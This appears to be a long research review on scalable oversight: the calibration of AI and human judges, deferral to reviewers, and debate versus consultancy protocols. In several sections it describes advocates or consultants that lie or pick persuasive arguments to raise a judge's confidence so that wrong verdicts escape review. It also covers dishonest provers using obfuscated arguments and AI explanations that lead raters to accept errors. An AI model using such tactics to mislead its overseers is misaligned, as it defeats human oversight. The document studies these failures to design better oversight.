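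There is good evidence that better calibration doesn't always mean better deferral. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of a language model built for making decisions. The largest had higher calibration error than the smaller ones but was the best at deferral. With the least confident 20% of hard cases set aside, it was 94.7% accurate on the rest, compared with 92.5% for the smallest. Improving calibration can also make deferral worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme confidence, produced calibrated confidence but made right and wrong answers harder to separate. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence after training, only modestly improves how well confidence ranks answers, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

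*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict 25 clinical conditions. It found that setting aside uncertain cases tended to help less, and sometimes hurt, for conditions where the models were worse calibrated on patients with the rarer outcome. This is a correlation across conditions, and whatever makes a condition hard to predict may damage both calibration and ranking.

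The objection is right about judges whose future cases resemble their past ones. But fitting a threshold is itself a kind of calibration at a single point on the scale, and it takes labelled cases to find the score at which the error rate crosses 10%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a system that accepts one model's confident verdicts and escalates the rest to GPT-6. With 96 labelled items, a cautious rule for choosing the threshold escalated a median of 32% of cases, and with 384 it escalated 13%. A fitted threshold also suits only one set of costs, whereas a calibrated judge can use a new threshold immediately. If an error on certain cases costs 2,000 instead of 100, those cases need 99.5% confidence, and D's cut-off of 97% would let too many through.

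### What an adversary does to a fitted threshold

The usual reply to the objection is that a threshold fitted on past cases fails when an adversary changes how often high-confidence verdicts are right. Suppose D uses its 97% cut-off, and an advocate finds arguments that raise its confidence to 99% on 200 of the 400 doubtful cases without changing any verdicts. D now keeps 800 cases, of which 103 are wrong, and defers 200. The cost rises from 4,600 to 12,300. Verdicts at 99% confidence are now right only 87% of the time, and no one could detect this from the scores alone.

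*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes the same problem in the evaluation of language models, under the name "transport failure". Researchers learn how a judge's scores relate to the true quality of one model's answers, then use the scores to rate another model on the same prompts. If the new model writes in a style that raises the judge's scores, the old relation no longer holds. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports a similar problem. Its fitted thresholds kept errors close to a 15% target on new images of the same kind, but the guarantee began to fail when the researchers corrupted the images.

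This reply is a good objection to a stale threshold, but it doesn't show that calibration is better than ranking. The same arguments would have fooled Judge B, which was calibrated before the attack, and it would also have cost 12,300. The comparison changes only if the judge stays calibrated during the attack. It would then report 87% on the affected group, defer all 1,000 cases, and cost 10,000. An evaluator with labelled cases from the attack could get the same result by refitting D's threshold, and would need the same kind of cases to check whether B had stayed calibrated.

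There is still a case for measuring under argument, whichever property one measures. Calibration also keeps two advantages over a refitted threshold. First, a judge that stays calibrated against a range of advocates doesn't need new labels each time the advocate changes tactics, although a test can cover only the tactics its designers thought to include. Second, calibration limits the damage even if the arguments destroy the ranking. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), language models judged whether attacks on other models had produced harmful output. Under the shifts that attacks cause, their ability to separate harmful from harmless responses fell close to chance, and no choice of threshold fixed this. A calibrated judge there would report low confidence everywhere and pass every case to humans, like Judge C. That would take a lot of human work, but an overconfident judge would let the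 errors through.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

The totals so far assume that human reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they err on 20% of the 400 cases B defers, because the arguments that confused B also persuade them. The 80 extra errors add 8,000 to B's total, raising it to 12,600, above A's 10,000. The two judges have equal totals when reviewers err on 54 of the deferred cases, or 13.5%.

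Deferring these cases is still the right choice for B, since keeping them would cost 19,400 instead of 12,000. But the threshold has to move. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for passing cases from one classifier to another that may also be wrong:

defer when P(reviewer right) − P(judge right) > r/L

With the example's costs, a case is worth reviewing only if the reviewer's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than the judge's. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time on every case, the judge should defer when its confidence is below 70%, instead of below 90%. The ceiling on a calibrated judge's cost per case also rises from 10 to 30.

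The relevant error rate for reviewers is their rate on the cases that reach them, after they have read the same arguments as the judge. Their overall error rate can be very misleading. Suppose reviewers would get 8% of all 1,000 cases wrong. If those 80 errors were spread evenly, 32 would fall among the 400 cases B defers, and B would cost 7,800. If all 80 fell among the deferred cases, because people struggle with the same cases as the judge, the error rate there would be 20% and B would cost 12,600.

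Reviewers also have limited time. If they can check only 200 of B's 400 doubtful cases and the rest take effect unreviewed, B costs 12,300, and it needs about 260 reviews to match A. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of deferred cases has the same effect as raising the cost of each review. When there are more doubtful cases than the cap allows, the ranking alone determines which ones are reviewed, which is another reason to value discrimination. Calibration still helps in deciding how many reviewers to employ, since a calibrated judge's confidence can be used to estimate the number of errors among unchecked cases.

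Misleading arguments should make a judge less sure, but a judge that is less sure defers more cases, which worsens the shortage of reviewers. If B lost confidence in 300 of its 600 safe verdicts, its reviewers would face 700 cases instead of 400. An adversary could therefore gain by causing doubt as well as false confidence, unless the cases left unreviewed can wait.

### Learning when to defer

If reviewers are better at some cases than others, the judge's confidence alone isn't enough to decide which cases to send them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a skin cancer detection model with low confidence on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these, the model should still make the diagnosis. The paper proposes "learning to defer", which trains the model on the human's past decisions as well as the right answers,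 to minimise the errors of the two together. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when deferring carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They argue that estimating the two probabilities separately and then comparing them wastes the model's capacity. In their example, the expert classifies one of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups, whereas one trained together with its deferral rule can specialise in the other group.

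Like a fitted threshold, this method can fail when an overseer faces a new style of persuasive argument. It learns from past cases how accurate the model and the human are, and the new style can change the accuracy of both.

### Splitting cases between AI and human raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a simple version of deferral in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. Humans rated the sentences for which the rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

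| Who rated | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Humans alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with humans on low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with humans shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain came from 280 sentences on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the humans were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same data they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

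These reviewers were wrong on 29% of the cases they received, well above the 13.5% error rate at which Judge B loses its advantage over Judge A. At the invented prices, the split would barely pay for itself, because human review prevented about 11 errors per 100 sentences, saving 10.8 per sentence, and each review cost 10. A later group of raters who saw the AI's evidence was right 84.5% of the time, although it included people who had practised in earlier rounds.

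The raters' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's wider safety plans, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may simply accept the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues found this pattern when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and judgment along with its evidence. On sentences the AI had got wrong, these raters did worse than unaided ones. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right (79% accuracy against 71% unaided) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, even this help made no measurable difference.

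Two follow-up studies on wider sets of tasks found much less benefit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paired human raters with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. Splitting the questions by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. On the deception tasks, the closest to oversight, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

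*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 safety-related items on which people and AI did about equally well. Committees of three raters scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. Real methods for choosing between them fell far short of that. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, the best method for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. Adjusting the AI's confidence reduced its calibration error overall but didn't reliably make it better at picking out mistakes, as the objection from ranking predicts.

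*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found a similar limit when the reviewer was a stronger model instead of a person. It measured how well a model's low confidence predicts that escalating would correct a wrong answer. Low confidence was a useful signal on two question-answering benchmarks but closer to chance on the others. Cases where a model has low confidence are often hard for any reviewer too.

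The human and AI mistakes in Shi and colleagues' data overlapped in this way. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of all items but on only about 36% of those the AI got wrong. The overlap was greater when an AI helped. In one condition, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers for the raters to check. The committees' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to conditions at random, so the help may not be the only cause. Still, overall accuracy alone would suggest that the committees had become better overseers, even though they were correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes.

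## Can a judge in principle stay calibrated against an opponent who chooses the arguments?

A judge can stay calibrated if it knows how its opponent chooses arguments and accounts for that selection. Even if it knows nothing about the opponent, it can become calibrated as long as it learns after each verdict whether the verdict was correct. People overseeing a stronger AI system often have neither kind of information, so much of the theory is about finding substitutes.

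### When the judge knows the advocate's strategy

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether an advocate can gain by persuading a judge who reasons perfectly and knows what the advocate is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result in full. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

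Without evidence the judge would acquit everyone, and with conclusive evidence she would convict the 30% who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she gives each of these 60 people a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all. She is certain, correctly, that the other 40 are innocent.

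The judge is perfectly calibrated, yet she convicts twice as many people as are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without hearing any arguments. Correct updating only requires her average belief to equal the true rate of guilt, which is 30%. Her beliefs meet that requirement because she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. Within that limit, the prosecutor can distribute her beliefs across cases as he likes, and he puts as many as possible at exactly 50%, the lowest probability at which she convicts.

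The same limit applies to a judge who demands more certainty. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, the prosecutor can get at most 30/0.9, or about 33, convictions per 100 defendants, and only about three of those convicted would be innocent. So an advocate can influence a calibrated judge's decisions, but calibration limits the harm, and requiring more certainty before acting lowers that limit.

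Testing the advocate's own calibration doesn't prevent steering either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses a decision-maker who trusts an expert's forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test on past data. Honest forecasts pass, but so can others that benefit the expert more. For example, the prosecutor could announce a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, and his forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

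The judge's calibration depends on whether it knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and whether the prosecutor is unable to hide or distort the findings. A consultant who secretly writes 16 drafts and submits the most convincing one violates both conditions.

### When the judge misjudges the advocate

Suppose a consultant is honest with probability q, meaning that it argues for the true answer, and otherwise lies. It wins the judge's agreement 90% of the time when honest and 30% of the time when lying. The share of agreements that are right is then

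0.9q / (0.9q + 0.3(1 − q))

If q is 0.5, this is 75%, so a judge who reports 75% confidence whenever it agrees is calibrated. The table shows what happens when the consultant changes but the judge keeps reporting 75%.

| Consultant honest | Lies that win agreement | Cases in which the judge agrees | Agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 43% |
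| 75% | 30% | 75% | 90% |

If lies become twice as persuasive, the judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If the consultant instead lies more often, so that q falls to 0.2, the judge is overconfident by 32 points, even though no argument is more convincing than before.

The judge cannot identify the problem from how often it agrees. If it starts agreeing in 75% of cases, lies may have become more persuasive, making its agreements right only 60% of the time, or the consultant may have become more honest, making them right 90% of the time. Experiments that assign the consultant's side by coin flip fix q at 50%, so a judge can learn from them how persuasive lies are but not how common lies will be in use. People also tend to discount one-sided advocates too little.

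Simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* show how much these numbers can vary between two question sets, even with the same pair of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the answers and decided whether to accept them.

| | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Humanity's Last Exam (harder) |
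|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's initial answers that were right | 76% | 19% |
| Right answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 67% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 15% | 32% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 94% | 15% |

A judge that kept its 94% confidence from the easier questions would have been overconfident by almost 80 points on the harder ones, even though nobody had told Sonnet to deceive it.

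### Calibration against any adversary

A judge that gets enough feedback can stay calibrated without knowing the advocate's strategy. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* for a forecaster playing against "Nature", which can choose any sequence of events. In the usual illustration, the forecaster gives a chance of rain each day and an adversary controls the weather. By choosing its forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the adversary does. For an overseer, "rain" would mean that the claim under review is true.

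The forecaster has to randomise. If it follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple way to randomise. The forecaster uses only evenly spaced numbers, such as multiples of 10%, and records the error at each. Suppose it has rained on 34 of the 50 days with a forecast of 60%, four more than expected, and on 20 of the 40 days with a forecast of 70%, eight fewer than expected. So 60% has been too low and 70% too high. The forecaster now chooses 60% with probability two-thirds and 70% with probability one-third, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the errors.

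If it rains, a forecast of 60% makes the record worse and a forecast of 70% improves it. If it stays dry, the reverse holds. On average the two effects nearly cancel, and they cancel more closely on a finer grid, so neither rain nor dry weather reliably damages the record. The forecaster can always find a pair of neighbouring forecasts like this unless some forecast has no error, and then it uses that one.

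Foster and Hart call this method "backcasting" because it only repairs the forecaster's past record and doesn't predict anything. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can pass a calibration test, as Ann, the coin-flipping judge, would.

A theorem by Sandroni extends the problem to other tests. If a test finishes after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too.

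The calibration guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses each outcome before seeing the forecast for it. Oversight usually meets this condition, since a judge's report doesn't change whether a claim is true. The amount of feedback required is a bigger obstacle. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) proves an upper bound on total error over T forecasts that grows slightly more slowly than T^(2/3), so the bound on average error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.1 after a thousand forecasts and 0.01 after a million.

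The most serious obstacle is that the judge may never learn whether its verdicts were right. Deferring to humans can make this worse. If they review only the doubtful cases that the judge passes to them, the judge gets no feedback on its confident verdicts, where overconfidence does the most harm.

Random audits of all verdicts would fill part of the gap. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. Over T rounds, its method checks the right answer in a random share of about 1/T^(1/3) and falls short of the chosen rate by a similar amount. That would mean on the order of 100 audits for a thousand cases, or 10,000 for a million. The result doesn't carry over directly to calibration, and audits need someone who can establish the truth, which may not be possible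 for the hardest questions.

### Prover–estimator debate

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent only has to give sensible probabilities, not locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

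The prover earns points by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a 40% chance of being true, and the prover claims this is too low and breaks the subclaim into parts. The prover gains 0.3 points if the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply 70% for the whole, and loses 0.1 if they imply 30%. In the last round, the human's answer replaces the implied probability. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human.

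Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, knowing that exactly one is false but not which. In earlier versions of debate, the opponent had to pick out the false one, with a one in ten chance of success. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that one is false. The prover can only guess which one that is, so it probably picks a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by just 10 points. If the prover repeats the trick on that subclaim, the error falls to about one point, and the prover gets almost no reward.

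Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator, using somewhat more computation than the prover, whose probabilities the prover cannot on average tell apart from the truth. The estimator is in effect calibrated against every test the prover can run. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

The proof shows that such an estimator exists but does not give a practical way to find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which would take too much computation to obtain, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the estimator may still do badly on a particular one.

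A prover with a true claim can lose if its argument is fragile. The paper measures fragility with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ rises, so the protocol suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. (A revision in July 2026 corrected this definition, after a mistake in the original one had invalidated the main theorem.)

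*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems without asking anyone for probabilities. The critic either shows that the argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random to challenge. If a prover says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when no majority does, at least a quarter of its claims of support are false, so the chance that ten independent random challenges to those claims all miss a false one is at most 6%.

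This guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. But catching a lie takes many more debates when subclaims have subclaims of their own. With three layers, the chance of catching a lie in one debate may be only 1 in 64, so it would take about 190 debates to catch one with 95% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. So where an argument is robust and someone can check individual pieces of it, random sampling can provide much of the assurance that the estimator's calibration was meant to provide.

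### Allowing for human error

These debates still rely on the human to answer the final question correctly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that a conclusion based on many human judgments should survive a few wrong ones, because people make mistakes anyway. This robustness also makes lies easier to catch. If a conclusion would hold even with any 1% of the answers wrong, an advocate must falsify more than 1% of them to reach a false conclusion. About 300 random checks would then find a false answer 95% of the time, without an opposing debater. If a single false answer could change the conclusion, the checker would have to go through every answer.

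Random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones, which an advocate can seek out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as a problem for future protocols and point to a proposal by Irving. He assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. The critic in a debate may overrule the human on some questions, but it must commit in advance to a rule that selects no more than a fraction ε of them. The prover wins only if its argument still holds after those changes. The full rule would be too large to write down, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of the critic instead. It asks the copy whether it would overrule the human on a given question, and tests the copy on a random sample to check that it doesn't overrule too often.

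It is hard to decide which questions the fraction ε should cover. People might err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards that 1%, and the human would then be wrong most of the time. Researchers could instead define ε over the questions that debates produce, which they can observe. They would then have to show that people rarely err on questions that debaters may have chosen because people err on them.

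The proposal can also fail when the prover is honest. All questions about one narrow topic may make up less than 1% of ordinary questions, so the critic could overrule the human on every one of them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with a different kind of human error, mistakes made while carrying out a check. In its main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round the organiser picks one requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares the AI's answer with the records. The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each passed check multiplies a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. The organiser accepts the claim when the measure reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim.

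Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most f, and the human executes each check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

b = 1 − c(1 − f)

so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/b. The limit δ holds however the AI adapts its answers to the dialogue. If an honest AI also answers adequately with probability at least a, a true claim survives n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

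A longer review therefore lets fewer false claims through, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, f is 0.2 and the AI always answers adequately. The human performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. Reviews of two to eleven checks keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one below 20%.

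A schedule with 100 requirements is much harder to certify. If it has a single conflict, a random check has only a 1% chance of picking the right requirement. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly and δ is 5%, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to be accepted. The guaranteed chance that a sound schedule passes them all is practically zero. Raising that chance to 90% would require the organiser to make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks. This reliability would have to hold even against an AI that presents accurate answers in a confusing way, so a good average in a user study wouldn't establish it.

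The limit δ also doesn't give the chance that an accepted claim is false, because that depends on how many of the AI's claims are true. Suppose a review accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. If half the claims are true, about 95% or more of the accepted ones are true. If only one claim in twenty is true, that share could be as low as 49%. The review has a proven limit on how often it accepts false claims, but to state a calibrated confidence, the judge would still need to know how often the AI makes them.

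## What happens to human judges' confidence in debate and consultancy?

In all four experiments comparing the two protocols, people who judged debates were about ten percentage points more accurate than people who questioned a single consultant, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The reliability of confident verdicts varied much more between experiments. Confident judges of debates were right 94% of the time in one and less than half the time in another.

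### When the judge cannot read the story

In the story experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people took turns as advocates and judges. Twelve were students on a university debate team and six were on the research team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. The judges competed on a leaderboard ranked by a version of the log score, and they saw the right answer after each session, so they could learn from their mistakes.

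| Advocates and protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. In three of the four conditions, judges averaged below that, although they were right in 74% to 80% of cases. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of these low scores. In human consultancies, it lowered the score by at most 0.2 on average. Without the penalty, the score would have been −1.04 at best, while a judge who gave the same verdicts but reported 74% confidence every time would have scored −0.83.

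Chance accounts for part of each ECE. A perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would still have an average ECE of about 0.06 with 154 verdicts and 0.07 with 96. Michael and colleagues also added the consultancies partway through the study, and the group of participants changed over time. The difference between 0.11 and 0.17 is therefore only modest evidence that debate improves calibration.

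Judges in every condition were overconfident when they reported 90% to 100% confidence. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were still overconfident. Debate judges were therefore overconfident mainly in the high-confidence verdicts that a deferral rule would accept without review.

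A low ECE can also come from indecision. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities judges gave after every round, not just the final ones, GPT-4's debates had the lowest ECE, likely because many of those probabilities were between 50% and 60%. Ann, the coin-flipping judge, gets her perfect score in the same way.

Human consultants who defended the false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the true answer, judges were wrong more often, in 26% of sessions.

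Khan and colleagues used similar questions but more persuasive AI advocates and more carefully chosen judges. They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Each advocate was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

These judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Their Brier scores were also better in debates, where they were underconfident.

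The judges' confidence was a good guide to which verdicts to defer. In one version of the protocol, judges read a finished debate without asking questions. Deferring every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Out of 100 questions, about four errors would take effect and about eight would go to a reviewer. The deferred verdicts were right about 77% of the time, more often than the judges' confidence implied. Debate was also more accurate than consultancy at every other threshold.

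Either of two design features could explain why these judges avoided the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found at the top of the scale. The confidence scale stopped at 95%, so judges could not claim to be nearly certain, and the selection process favoured careful reasoners.

### When the judge already has an opinion

Judges in the story experiments start with almost no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first estimate was within five points of 50%. A person overseeing an AI system, however, will often have a view before hearing any arguments.

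Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultant could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

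Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancies. Their final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After consultancy, they did worse than if they had always reported 50% confidence, which scores 0.25. Judges were overconfident in both protocols, especially when their confidence was above 80%. They would have scored better in both by reporting the group's overall accuracy as their confidence in every verdict, which gives 0.21 for debate and 0.24 for consultancy.

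Part of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. All 68 people took part in the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges' accuracy before the arguments was similar in the two protocols, so the chosen judges probably didn't know much more about the claims than the full group. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice.

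The consultancy results also show how much a judge's final answer depended on the consultant's.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge ended up agreeing with the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The same | 135 | 90% |
| False | The same | 90 | 81% |
| True | The opposite | 83 | 75% |
| False | The opposite | 140 | 51% |

Judges showed signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They ended up agreeing with the consultant in 86% of the sessions where it argued for their first answer and 60% of those where it argued against it. Still, consultants often changed judges' minds, even when the judges had been right. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

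Overall, judges accepted 84% of the true answers that consultants defended and 63% of the false ones. Since about half of the answers were false, only 56% of the answers they accepted were true. When they rejected the consultant's answer, they were right 71% of the time. An overseer with this record should be less confident when it agrees with the consultant than when it disagrees.

Consultancy also strengthened some mistaken beliefs. Among judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and 10 points after debate.

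Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one question, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then lost interest. The 507 participants were recruited online, and each judged only one debate or consultancy. The advocates were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

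The table shows the results before and after the arguments. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Human judges | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% → 49% | 57% → 73% | 6 → 25 |
| Debate | 92 | 41% → 58% | 58% → 68% | 17 → 10 |

Consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 25. Debate raised both confidence and accuracy, and the gap shrank. During debates, 21% of judges switched from the false answer to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. During consultancies, 20% switched to the true answer and 23% switched to the false one.

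Participants rated how confident they felt from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Someone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right but might reasonably report 10 on this scale. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore doesn't measure overconfidence exactly, though its growth during consultancy is still informative.

The accuracy results are less certain than the change in confidence. The debate group began with only 41% of its answers right, so it had more room to improve. It finished 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the samples were small, and the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The rise in confidence during consultancy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

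The average gap between confidence and accuracy after debate also combines two groups of judges with very different gaps. Before seeing the specific question, participants chose between two general statements about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. Those who chose correctly were 70% accurate after debate, with an average confidence of 66%, while those who chose wrongly were 44% accurate, with an average confidence of 70%. Debate had raised the second group's accuracy from 20%, but it left them about 25 points overconfident. After consultancy, judges who had chosen wrongly were 34% accurate and 74% confident.

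Confidence still helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Among judges who had seen a debate, including some who then discussed it with others, 61% of verdicts were right. The 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, and the rest were right about 56% of the time.

In the earlier deferral example, a verdict is worth keeping only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The confident verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study would meet that standard, since 94% of them were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, 75% of the most confident quarter of verdicts were right, so those verdicts would still have to go to a reviewer.

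### When judges discuss the question with others

Carro and colleagues had some participants discuss the question in an online chat after they had seen the debate and given a verdict. Some talked with other people for three to ten minutes, and the rest talked with two language models, each arguing for a different answer.

| Discussion partners | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
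| Other people | 127 | 63% → 62% | 66% → 71% | 3 → 9 |
| Two language models | 105 | 54% → 57% | 71% → 76% | 17 → 19 |

Judges' confidence rose by about five points in both debate and consultancy, but their accuracy did not reliably change. If low-confidence cases were sent to a reviewer, fewer would be sent after either kind of discussion, even though the verdicts were no better.

Voting combines several people's judgments without making anyone more confident. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted the verdicts they had given before any discussion. The majority was right in 63% of the 72 groups. Giving confident judges more weight raised this to 65%, a difference of two groups.

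### How language-model judges differ

Carro and colleagues ran the same protocols with language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had much more knowledge of the subjects than the human participants did, and arguments affected its confidence differently from theirs.

| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Verdicts | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 192 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 81% | 1 → 5 |
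| Debate | 190 | 85% → 79% | 86% → 85% | 1 → 6 |

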